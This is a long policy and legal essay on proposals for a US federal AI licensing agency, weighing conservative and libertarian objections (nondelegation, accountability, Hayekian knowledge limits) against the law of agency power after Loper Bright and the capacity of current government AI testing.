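# Conservative and libertarian objections to an expert AI licensing agency, and the law of agency power after Loper Bright

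## What an AI licensing agency is, and where a federal agency gets its power

An AI licensing agency would be a US federal body whose permission companies would need before training or releasing the most capable AI models. No such agency exists, but members of Congress and some AI executives have proposed various versions of one since 2023. They fear that a very capable model could help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons, and that examining it only after release would be too late to prevent this. Conservative and libertarian critics object that the agency would give lawmaking power and wide discretion to unelected officials. They base this objection partly on political principle and partly on a series of Supreme Court decisions, the best known from 2024, that narrow what federal agencies may do.

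### Licensing and its alternatives

A licensing regime is a legal rule that forbids an activity until a public body permits it. For example, a builder needs a license from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before starting construction on a hydroelectric project. In AI, the activity would be training or releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. Bills often identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation (10^26 operations, for instance) above which a legal duty applies. The fullest current example of a licensing bill is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a "full-on licensing regime" because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

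Under a licensing regime, a developer may not release an AI system until the agency approves it, so the agency can block a release by doing nothing. Four other tools come up in the same debates, and each lets a developer go ahead if the government does not respond.

Registration requires a developer only to provide information. Under the CLEAR Act, a bill that Senator Schiff (2026) introduced with Senator John Curtis in February, a developer would file a notice with the Register of Copyrights before releasing a generative model. The notice would summarize the copyrighted works used to train the model, and the developer would not need the Register's consent to release it.

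Incident reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, with deadlines that depend on severity. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

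A mandatory audit is done by an outside examiner. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would be audited twice a year by an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government. The models themselves would not need a license. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, points out that the draft relies on audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto over release, although fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

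Under an emergency power to halt AI models, a model is lawful until an official orders it stopped. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a power in July 2026. Their bill, as described in Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

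Some of these tools come close to licensing. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have a licensing agency's power if it could keep models that do badly off the market, but not if it could only require the test. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "license" broadly, to include any agency permit, approval, registration or "other form of permission", so the legal rules on licensing may apply even if a bill's drafters use a gentler word.

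### From a statute to a decision

A federal agency gets its power from statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. The Commerce Department, for example, cannot begin licensing AI models merely because its officials think it wise. A delegation is a grant of power, made by Congress in a statute, that lets an agency make binding rules or decisions. An agency's discretion is the room the statute leaves it to choose among lawful outcomes.

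Suppose Congress passed a short law that barred anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a license from a new agency. The agency would have to grant the license if the developer showed that the model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This law would leave many details open, including which tests count as showing this, who runs them, and how long the agency may take.

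The agency would settle such general points by rule under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review them. The usual method is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule takes effect. Courts can block a rule if the answers are inadequate. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a Clean Air Act rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to respond adequately to one concern that commenters raised. An AI agency could expect long, expert comments from companies with the money to sue.

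Individual applications follow a different process. The APA classes licensing as adjudication, the process by which an agency decides a particular case, and "licensing" there includes denying, suspending, revoking and attaching conditions to a license as well as granting it. Conditions could matter as much as refusals, because an agency that approved every applicant could still shape the industry by, for example, requiring developers to sell only to customers they have vetted. Section 558 of the Act requires the agency to deal with an application within a reasonable time. It also normally requires the agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking the license, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An agency that exists to prevent catastrophes would probably use that last exception often.

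The agency would next have to enforce the rules against developers who release a model without a license or break the license's terms. Courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision *not* to enforce, which may displease both supporters and critics of licensing. A company that believed officials were too lenient with a rival would struggle to get a judge to intervene, unless Congress had written enforcement guidelines into the statute.

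A developer that loses before the agency can go to federal court once the decision is final. Judges may set aside a decision that exceeds the statute, skips a required procedure or rests on poor reasoning. They may also order the agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, which matters under licensing because delay amounts to refusal. A company that wins after a year of litigation will often have its application sent back to the agency for a new decision, and it gets no compensation for the year because the APA does not allow money damages. If Congress wrote the standard so loosely that a judge had "no law to apply", courts could not review the decision at all, though the Supreme Court keeps that exception narrow.

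### What the statute means, what the facts are, what policy to adopt

How hard a court looks at an agency's decision depends on whether the agency was interpreting the law, finding facts or making policy. A single application under the imaginary statute could involve all three. Suppose the developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for ordinary training and another 4 × 10^25 to generate synthetic text for the model to learn from. The model is over the threshold if the second figure counts as training, and whether it counts is a question about what the statute means. Whether the finished model can break into a hospital network without human help is a question of fact. The agency makes a policy choice when it decides how much of that ability to tolerate, given that the hospital's defenders could use the same model to find the security flaws first.

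Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In 2024, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. An agency's lawyers may still persuade a judge that their reading is correct, but they no longer win merely because it is reasonable.

Courts defer more to agencies on questions of fact than on questions of law. After a formal hearing, a court upholds the agency's finding if substantial evidence supports it, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. In less formal proceedings, courts apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which the agency must show that it reasoned its way to its factual and policy choices and had support for them. The Congressional Research Service regards the difference in how much evidence the two tests require as nominal.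 The distinction between law and fact is older than the APA. In a passage of *Loper Bright* that appears in Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Agency Decisions (APA Section 706)*, the majority recalled that New Deal-era courts often treated agencies' factual findings as binding if there was evidence for them, but interpreted statutes themselves.

Courts also review an agency's policy choices under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The leading case, *State Farm* (1983), concerned a federal decision to drop a requirement for automatic restraints in cars. Under that case, a court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's, but the agency still loses if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The court must judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave at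 the time and may not supply better ones. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that reverses a policy has to explain the reversal but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. A new administration could therefore tighten or loosen license standards without a change in the statute.

Real disputes are harder to sort into these categories than the example suggests. *After Chevron*, by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, recounts some of the puzzles that the dissenters in *Loper Bright* listed, including whether the western gray squirrels of Washington State are a "distinct" population under the Endangered Species Act. A biologist would call that a biological question, but the majority thought judges quite capable of handling technical questions when they depend on a statute's words. "Unreasonable risk" in an AI statute is likewise part legal standard and part engineering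 judgment. Congress can reduce the difficulty by expressly giving the choice to the agency, as it did when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define a "substantial safety hazard". A court then decides the limits of the agency's authority and, as Bamberger and colleagues read the decision, leaves alone the agency's choices within those limits. The agency would still have to exercise that discretion reasonably.

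### Where the proposal came from

The idea became widely known on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. The agency would be able to revoke the licenses of developers that failed to meet safety standards. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, the Democrat and Republican who led the subcommittee, published a short legislative framework, less detailed than a bill. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, on conditions such as testing models before deployment and reporting incidents.

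President Trump's second administration instead made deregulation its AI policy, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. The following month, Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the announcement of Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order that would allow future models with serious security implications to be released only once they had been "proven safe". According to CSIS, the order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme, though in the same month the government used export-control law to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

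No federal statute yet requires a license to train or release an AI model. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their testing bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with Trump still opposed to regulation. By December, three substantial frontier-model bills were in circulation, including the MONITOR Act, but none had become law. The latest step came from the White House and the companies. On December 6, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

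Opponents of such a statute make two complaints that are easy to confuse. The first is that a licensing agency would be wrong in principle, because unelected officials would in effect be making law, would know too little to do it well, and would end up serving the wrong people. This complaint would stand even if every court upheld the agency, and a libertarian who expects that outcome has more reason to press it. The second is a prediction that, after the decisions of recent years, judges would not let the agency do its work. Even someone who strongly supports AI licensing can share that prediction and worry about it.

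## The objection that licensing officials would be making law

The objection that licensing officials would be making law is about who has the right to decide, so it applies even if the officials are brilliant and honest. Critics argue that only Congress may make rules that bind private conduct. A standard such as "safe enough to release" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. On this view, the agency's criteria are therefore laws written by unelected officials.

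### Only Congress may make binding rules

Article I of the Constitution vests all the legislative powers it grants in Congress. In *The Rise and Rise of the Administrative State*, Lawson (1994) concluded from this and other provisions that the regulatory state built since the New Deal is unconstitutional, by which he means contrary to what the Constitution's words meant to the public that ratified it. He treats whether to follow the Constitution as a separate question, just as a cook can work out what a recipe prescribes and still decide that the dish is not worth making.

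Lawson asks the reader to imagine a Goodness and Niceness Commission that could make rules promoting goodness and niceness in every area that Congress may regulate. If the commission's rules counted as executive acts because they carried out a statute, Congress could hand over all its power in a sentence, and the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power, would forbid nothing. Lawson thinks federal law is full of smaller versions of this commission. One of his examples is the Federal Communications Commission's power to grant broadcast licenses when doing so serves "public convenience, interest, or necessity". He would presumably think the same of an AI license that depended on whether a model was safe enough.

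Critics of agency power disagree about when an official's decision becomes lawmaking. Lawson accepts that some policymaking discretion is properly executive. His test is that Congress must make whatever policy decisions are important enough to the statutory scheme that Congress must make them. He admits that this is circular but considers it a fair first approximation. Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia, is stricter. In *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014), he defines legislative power as the power to make rules that bind or constrain subjects. Under that definition, any binding agency rule, however minor, would be legislation.

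Adler (2024), in *The Delegation Doctrine*, takes a milder position. He asks agencies to show that Congress gave them the power they claim, and to provide more evidence for broader or more unusual powers. An agency created by a clear licensing statute could easily pass this test. Someone who considers even that agency illegitimate needs a view closer to Lawson's or Hamburger's.

### How much "safe enough" leaves open

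Under the imaginary statute described earlier, a developer gets a license by showing that its model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Suppose testers estimate that releasing a certain model would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. One agency head might refuse every model that adds more than 1 in a million. Another might allow anything below 1 in 10,000, reasoning that the same models speed up medical research. Both would be applying the statute faithfully, but their limits differ by a factor of 100, and only the second would license the model.

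The critics' objection is strong when applied to general criteria. A numerical limit on risk would bind every developer, and few decisions, if any, would matter more to a licensing scheme. The objection is weaker against decisions on single applications, since applying a standard to particular facts is ordinary executive work. The imaginary statute also identifies an activity and a type of harm, which is much more guidance than the Goodness and Niceness Commission had. How far the agency would be making law therefore depends on how much Congress decides beforehand.

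Some writers on AI extend the argument to public bodies that cannot forbid anything. In November 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was reportedly preparing a package of AI legislation. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, attacked it in Townhall's *Schumer's Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State*. He objected to a public computing resource for AI developers and to giving a statutory basis to the AI Safety Institute, a federal standards body that President Biden had created by executive order. McGarry feared that the institute's voluntary standards would become rules in practice, because companies treat official suggestions as implied threats. Critics of a licensing agency don't need to show that voluntary standards would harden in this way, since the agency's standards would be compulsory from the start. But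 McGarry also accepts that the executive branch has a place in technology policy, because the issues often require more expertise than Congress has, so his disagreement with supporters of licensing is partly one of degree.

### What the early Congresses delegated

Lawson and Hamburger appeal to what the Constitution meant when it was adopted. Mortenson and Bagley (2021), in *Delegation at the Founding*, argue that the founders had no nondelegation doctrine at all. They found that the early Congresses passed dozens of laws letting officials make binding rules, often with little guidance, on some of the most consequential questions of the period. These laws covered patents, embargoes, quarantines, taxes on real property and dealings with Native Americans, among other subjects. Mortenson and Bagley also read more than ten thousand pages of recorded debate from the republic's first decade and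 found that speakers rarely even hinted that delegation was unconstitutional.

One of these early laws, passed by the First Congress in 1790, forbade anyone to trade with the Native American tribes without a federal license and required license holders to follow whatever trading rules the President prescribed. It gave the President almost no instructions about what those rules should contain.

Mortenson and Bagley say the founders were silent because they understood executive power as only the authority to carry out laws, "an empty vessel for Congress to fill". On this view, an official who made rules under a statute was executing it, even though Congress could have enacted the same rules itself. *Delegation at the Founding: A Response to the Critics* (2022) explains that a rule could be legislative from the point of view of the person making it and executive from the point of view of whoever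 had authorized it.

Originalists, who hold that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had at ratification, have attacked both the theory and the evidence. *Delegating or Divesting?* (Hamburger 2020) replies that eighteenth-century writers understood executive power as action, strength or force. On that view, Congress cannot turn rulemaking into an executive act merely by authorizing it. A commentary from the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Colorado, draws on the legal maxim, respected by the founders, that a delegate may not delegate. Because the people delegated Congress its power, the maxim would stop Congress from passing that power on.

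In *Nondelegation at the Founding*, Wurman reviews early practice, including the patent statutes and a 1798 property tax, and argues that some powers belonged exclusively to the legislature. He relies in part on Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1825 that Congress could not delegate powers that are "strictly and exclusively legislative". Marshall distinguished important subjects, which Congress must regulate itself, from those of less interest, where others may fill in the details. Mortenson and Bagley think Marshall meant only that Congress could not permanently cut itself out of lawmaking.

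The laws are the hardest part of the record for the critics to explain. They can set aside the 1790 trade law by treating relations with the tribes as a kind of foreign affairs, in which the President has powers of his own, but they need other exceptions for other laws. Mortenson and Bagley call these exceptions "reverse-engineered" and find no trace of them in the founders' discussions. That silence is weaker evidence than the laws, since legislators can overlook a principle they would have accepted if someone had raised it. A critic who lost the historical argument could still say that broad delegation is a bad way to govern. Mortenson and Bagley also qualify their own conclusion, saying that the founders accepted delegation at least as long as Congress could oversee and control the use of the power.

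### Whether elected officials control the agency

Supporters of licensing can list several ways elected officials would control an AI agency. Congress writes the statute and can amend it, sets the agency's budget, and can summon its head to hearings. The agency's leaders would normally owe their jobs to the President. Judges would also set aside decisions that went beyond the statute.

Bakst (2024), writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds these checks weak in practice in *Congress, Not Agencies, Should Answer Major Policy Questions*. He points out that Congress can use a spending bill to block a rule only for as long as the bill lasts. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new rule by a joint resolution, which senators cannot filibuster. But Presidents can and do veto resolutions against their own administrations' rules.

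Bakst's complaint reflects a real asymmetry. Congress can delegate power by an ordinary law, but if the President likes how the agency is using that power and vetoes a repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back. If Congress created an AI agency in 2027 and came to dislike its criteria in 2029, it could hold hearings and threaten the budget, but the criteria might not change. Courts would not solve this problem, because judges review whether an agency obeyed its statute and reasoned properly, not whether voters would have chosen the same level of risk.

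The agency's best claim to democratic control is probably that voters can replace the President. Bakst does not accept this as a substitute for legislation. A bill has to satisfy representatives of many constituencies as well as the President, and Bakst regards the resulting gridlock as "a feature, not a bug". A new administration can also easily undo the last one's policy. When the Supreme Court heard arguments about Chevron deference in January 2024, Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that the doctrine brought "shocks to the system every four or eight years" (Howe 2024, *Supreme Court likely to discard Chevron*). Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the example of broadband, where successive administrations had reversed each other's rules. An AI developer might plan a model to meet one President's licensing criteria and find that a new President has changed them by the time it applies.

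Accountability also depends on whether voters can tell whom to blame. Lawson cites a proposal by the legal scholar Martin Redish that a valid law should commit the legislators who pass it to a meaningful choice of values, so that voters can judge them by it. A law that required only "reasonable" safety would not do this. A senator who voted for it could take credit for safe AI, blame the agency for holding up a useful model, and blame it again after an accident. Existing checks do little about this problem, and hearings may make it worse by letting the senator blame the agency in public. Congress could reduce the problem by making more of the hard choices in the statute, and it could still create an agency.

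### AI changes faster than Congress can legislate

Supporters of delegation make the powerful reply that Congress would always be out of date if it tried to make all these choices itself. Justice Elena Kagan used AI to make a related point at the same oral argument in January 2024. In that case, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*, which was decided together with *Loper Bright*, a fishing company asked the Court to end Chevron deference. Kagan asked the company's lawyer, Roman Martinez, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill full of delegations to an agency. She said the bill would inevitably leave gaps because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject, according to the Supreme Court's transcript, *Relentless v Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024).

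Kagan thought Congress would want people who understand AI to fill those gaps. She said such officials have to consult others and report to a President who must win election, so they are at least somewhat accountable, while judges are neither expert nor accountable in this way. "We don't even know what the questions are about AI," she said of the Court, let alone the answers. Martinez replied that Congress needs to set the rules for AI and may delegate some policymaking discretion to agencies, but that courts must interpret the law once Congress has written it. Gorsuch asked whether anything in Martinez's case depended on judges making policy about AI, and Martinez said no.

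Kagan was comparing agencies with courts, so her example does not by itself show that Congress should leave the main decisions about AI to an agency. Martinez could agree that agencies should make some policy and still oppose deference to their reading of the law. On the comparison with Congress, Bullock (2024) notes in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that defenders of agencies have long considered them quicker and more flexible. He thinks this matters especially for AI, which people understand poorly even by the standards of new technologies and which often develops capabilities that nobody expected.

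A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. Suppose Congress requires a license for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because in that year a model needs about that much training to become dangerously good at hacking. Suppose also, for illustration, that better methods cut the training needed for any given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, while the largest developers quadruple the size of their training runs. After *t* years, the dangerous ability takes 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* operations and the largest run uses 10^26 × 4^*t*.

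| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the dangerous ability | Operations in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

Within a year, a developer could build the dangerous model with a third of the threshold amount and release it without a license. After three years, the developer would need less than 4% of that amount. Congress would have to act repeatedly to keep up, yet three and a half years after Altman's testimony, it has still not created a licensing agency. At the assumed rate, the training needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of about 47 in that time.

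The right direction for the threshold is less obvious. If Congress wants to keep covering models with the original hacking ability, the threshold should fall to 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year, which would probably bring in many smaller developers. If it wants to license only the few companies at the frontier, the threshold should rise toward 6.4 × 10^27. Measurements of training efficiency cannot settle which way to move it. The critics could fairly say that an agency free to move the number in either direction would be making law, because it would be deciding which businesses need the government's permission to release their products.

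Congress could avoid giving the agency this choice by writing a formula into the statute, such as a threshold that falls by two-thirds each year. The formula would be wrong as soon as progress sped up or slowed down. Alternatively, Congress could name the abilities that worry it and let the agency adjust the threshold to track them. The agency would then answer a mostly factual question about how much training a model now needs to reach those abilities. On Lawson's test this looks like filling a gap, because Congress has made the important decision. Hamburger could still object, since a lower threshold would bind developers who were not bound before.

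The speed of AI development is therefore a good reason to let an agency update technical details, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the law's aims. How much risk the public should bear in exchange for better medicines or cheaper software is a question about values, and Congress can still answer it as training methods improve. New dangers are a harder case because a list of dangerous abilities written one year may omit the one that matters most the next. An agency would need some power to add to the list, at least until Congress could vote.

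### A vote in Congress on each major rule

Many conservatives want agencies to keep drafting rules but to need Congress's approval for the important ones. Their preferred bill, the REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny), would require that approval for every major rule. Major rules include those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to significantly harm competition or innovation. A rule setting the criteria for frontier AI licenses would very probably qualify.

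At present, a rule takes effect unless Congress disapproves it. Under the version of the REINS Act described in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 277, REINS Act of 2023* (2023), a major rule would fail unless Congress enacted a resolution approving it within 70 legislative or session days. Congress could not reconsider the resolution until a new Congress took office. The President could put the rule into force without approval for one 90-day period, on grounds that include national security and an imminent threat to health or safety.

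This remedy fits the objection well because experts would still do the technical work, but members of Congress would have to vote for the result and answer for it at the next election. The AFL-CIO opposes the bill, arguing that it would let politics rather than scientific judgment determine regulation.

Requiring congressional approval would add delay to the time that notice-and-comment rulemaking already takes. Congress does not sit every day, so 70 legislative days usually last several months. If approval of a new compute threshold took six months, the training compute needed for a dangerous ability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 during that time, at the rate assumed above. If Congress let the deadline pass early in its two-year term, the agency might have to wait well over a year for another chance. Congress would also have many other rules to consider. The Congressional Budget Office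 counted an average of 93 major rules a year over five fiscal years.

These delays, which critics of licensing may welcome, would not always favor developers. The National Taxpayers Union's *Who Signs Off on Major Rules?* describes the current House bill as covering any major rule, which would include one that loosened the license criteria or raised the threshold to spare small companies. It could be worse if Congress banned unlicensed releases and then failed to approve the rule explaining how to get a license. Unless the ban took effect only once the rule was in place, or the agency could decide applications without the rule, no developer above the threshold could legally release a model.

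The bill would also exclude some of the agency's most important decisions. According to PolicyRisk's *HR142*, an online summary of the current version, it would not cover case-specific actions, which would presumably include approving or refusing a single model. An agency that wanted to avoid Congress could issue few general rules and develop its criteria one license at a time.

Sponsors have introduced the REINS Act in every Congress since 2009, but it has never advanced in the Senate. The House passed it in 2023 by 221 votes to 210, and Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, reintroduced it in January 2025. Almost all House Republicans support it, according to E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss*, but it is unlikely to get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Supporters tried and failed to attach a version to the 2025 budget bill, which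 needed only a simple majority in the Senate. A bill introduced in January 2026 would also require Congress to approve major executive orders, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 6971* (2026).

### Conservatives who accept strong regulators

The right is divided over administrative power, though House Republicans may agree about the REINS Act. Senator Hawley's licensing framework and testing bill show that some Republicans accept a strong regulator. The conservative legal scholar Adrian Vermeule rejects the constitutional objection itself. Mortenson and Bagley claim that the Constitution permits delegation under congressional control, and they credit Vermeule and Eric Posner, writing together in 2002, with the only earlier version of that claim they know of. Vermeule has since defended a powerful presidency and bureaucracy as means of pursuing the common good. His argument is about government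 in general, but a conservative who accepted it would have no principled reason to oppose an AI license.

These conservatives and their libertarian opponents worry about different concentrations of power. If no agency decides whether a model is safe enough to release, the company that built it decides, and nobody elected the company's executives either. That is a strong reason for someone who already distrusts large technology companies to want a regulator. A libertarian can answer that a company cannot fine or imprison people, and that customers who dislike its judgment can go elsewhere. That answer works better for ordinary products than for the dangers licensing is meant to address, because a hospital could lose its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack without ever having bought anything from the model's developer.

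The division reached the White House in 2026. In May, after reports that President Trump was considering a government veto over new AI models, Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (*Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, Washington Examiner, 2026) urged him to drop the idea. Marchand praised Trump's earlier AI policy but objected to making developers wait for bureaucrats' approval, as drug companies do. His organization had published much the same complaint about Schumer's plans eighteen months earlier. An elected official would at least control a presidential veto. But if the President created it without a new statute, Congress would have even less say than under the licensing agency the critics oppose.

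## The objection that experts would know too little and serve the wrong people

An agency with a clear mandate from Congress could still make bad decisions, and free-market critics expect that it would. They argue that officials would not know enough to judge the models, that the largest developers would come to control the agency, or that politicians would use licenses to reward friends and punish enemies. Each argument needs its own evidence, which is stronger for some than for others.

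### What a central office cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the knowledge argument against central planning of whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was willing to assume that planners could find the best scientific experts, but he thought the planners would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty. No office can collect such knowledge, because millions of people each hold a little of it and it soon goes out of date. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know why.

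A licensing official faces the same difficulty with a model's benefits. Tests can measure how well the model finds software flaws, but not what a rural clinic or a machine shop would do with it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares AI with the internet in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He argues that no lawmaker or regulator thirty years ago expected the internet to produce large e-commerce markets or a mass of small online businesses. An official weighing the internet's benefits against its risks then would have left out most of the benefits.

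Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, turned this line of thought into a rule in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). He summarized it on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2016): government should generally let people experiment with new technologies and deal with problems later, unless someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. The rule depends on the claim that people learn by trial and error. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer argues that precautionary rules stop companies from learning this way, so their products improve more slowly and cost more. Most of this loss is invisible because nobody can point to a product that never appeared.

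Officials have a personal reason to overlook losses the public can't see. Newspapers will name them if they license a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital, but patients never learn what they missed if officials refuse a model that would have helped to find a drug. Marchand, in the Washington Examiner, sees this bias in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and expects an AI agency to share it. Castro raises the related worry of delay in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, pointing out that developers often produce a new model within months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

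Another version of the argument is that experts cannot foresee all of AI's dangers. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an essay for the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Lyons (2026) borrows a distinction between risk, where people can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Trials can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model receives a nearly unlimited range of requests, and even its developer cannot predict every failure. Lyons concludes that a government certificate of safety would offer "at most a false sense of security".

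### Dangers too large for trial and error

Thierer's rule makes an exception for serious harm, so a supporter of licensing could accept the rule and argue that a model able to attack power grids falls within the exception. The supporter and Thierer would still disagree about who should have the burden of proof. Thierer would make the government show that a danger is serious before restricting anything, while a licensing agency would make the developer show that the danger is acceptable. Evidence about a new model is usually thin before release, so whoever has the burden is likely to lose.

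Trial and error works well when people can survive each mistake and trace its cause. If a restaurant fails, the owner loses money and other owners learn from it. If an AI model helps someone release an engineered pathogen, society also learns from it, but the pathogen kills people who had no part in the experiment.

A simple calculation shows when reviewing a model before release is worth the delay. Let *C* be the value of the benefits that the delay costs, *p* the chance that an unreviewed release leads to catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *d* the share of such catastrophes that the review would prevent. The review is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that delay costs $2 billion, a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, and the review would prevent half of them. It then pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.8%. If the reviewers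 are poor and would prevent only 5%, the chance has to be above 8%. (Wrongly refusing safe models would push both figures up.)

The knowledge argument therefore still applies to catastrophic risks, as a reason to think *d* may be low. Castro gives a separate reason: foreign developers will release models whose weights anyone can download, so attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere. A review might then only delay an attack, though the delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing their software.

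Hayek's premise fits these dangers less well than it fits the benefits. A few companies hold much of the important knowledge about what frontier models can do, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says they keep it secret for competitive reasons. An agency with legal powers could demand that knowledge, but no agency could demand what every shipper knows. Intelligence services also know things about hostile hackers that developers do not. Prices don't help much here because they leave out harm to people outside the transaction.

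Lyons's point about uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any official who promises that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the developer, who faces the same uncertainty and earns money from releasing the model. Congress could also set a more modest standard than safety. An agency can test whether a model breaks into a copy of a hospital's network, even if it cannot list everything else the model might do. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, is less hostile to regulation than Lyons, but he finds that FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if it were simply transferred, partly because officials would struggle to define the product and because the harms are so uncertain.

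### What the government can test now

How much a review would catch depends on who does the testing. The closest equivalent to a licensing agency's laboratory is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the AI Safety Institute and tests models that developers submit voluntarily. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

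*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, gives the center's budget as $15 million. IFP explains that this combined $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2026 with part of a $10 million loan spread over two years, the second of which ended in September. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put the allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's equivalent. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing.

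The administration has asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $27 million in fiscal 2027 and to pay for 34 new posts in the wider AI program, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). IFP estimates that a minimal center would cost $26 million, and that doing everything in the administration's own AI plan would take at least $84 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus setup costs.

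The center has problems besides money. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, that the replacement resigned after a few months, and that there has been no permanent head since. The center has also stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June to give the center a statutory basis.

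A licensing law that took effect now would therefore give a very small staff a great deal of power. But the staff's size is a weak argument against ever having such a law, since Congress can fund more staff, and many critics of licensing want it to. Castro asks Congress to give the center more money for evaluating frontier models, and Londoño praises its voluntary tests as an early warning system. If the center's staff can recognize a dangerous model that a developer submits voluntarily, they can also recognize it when the law requires the developer to submit it.

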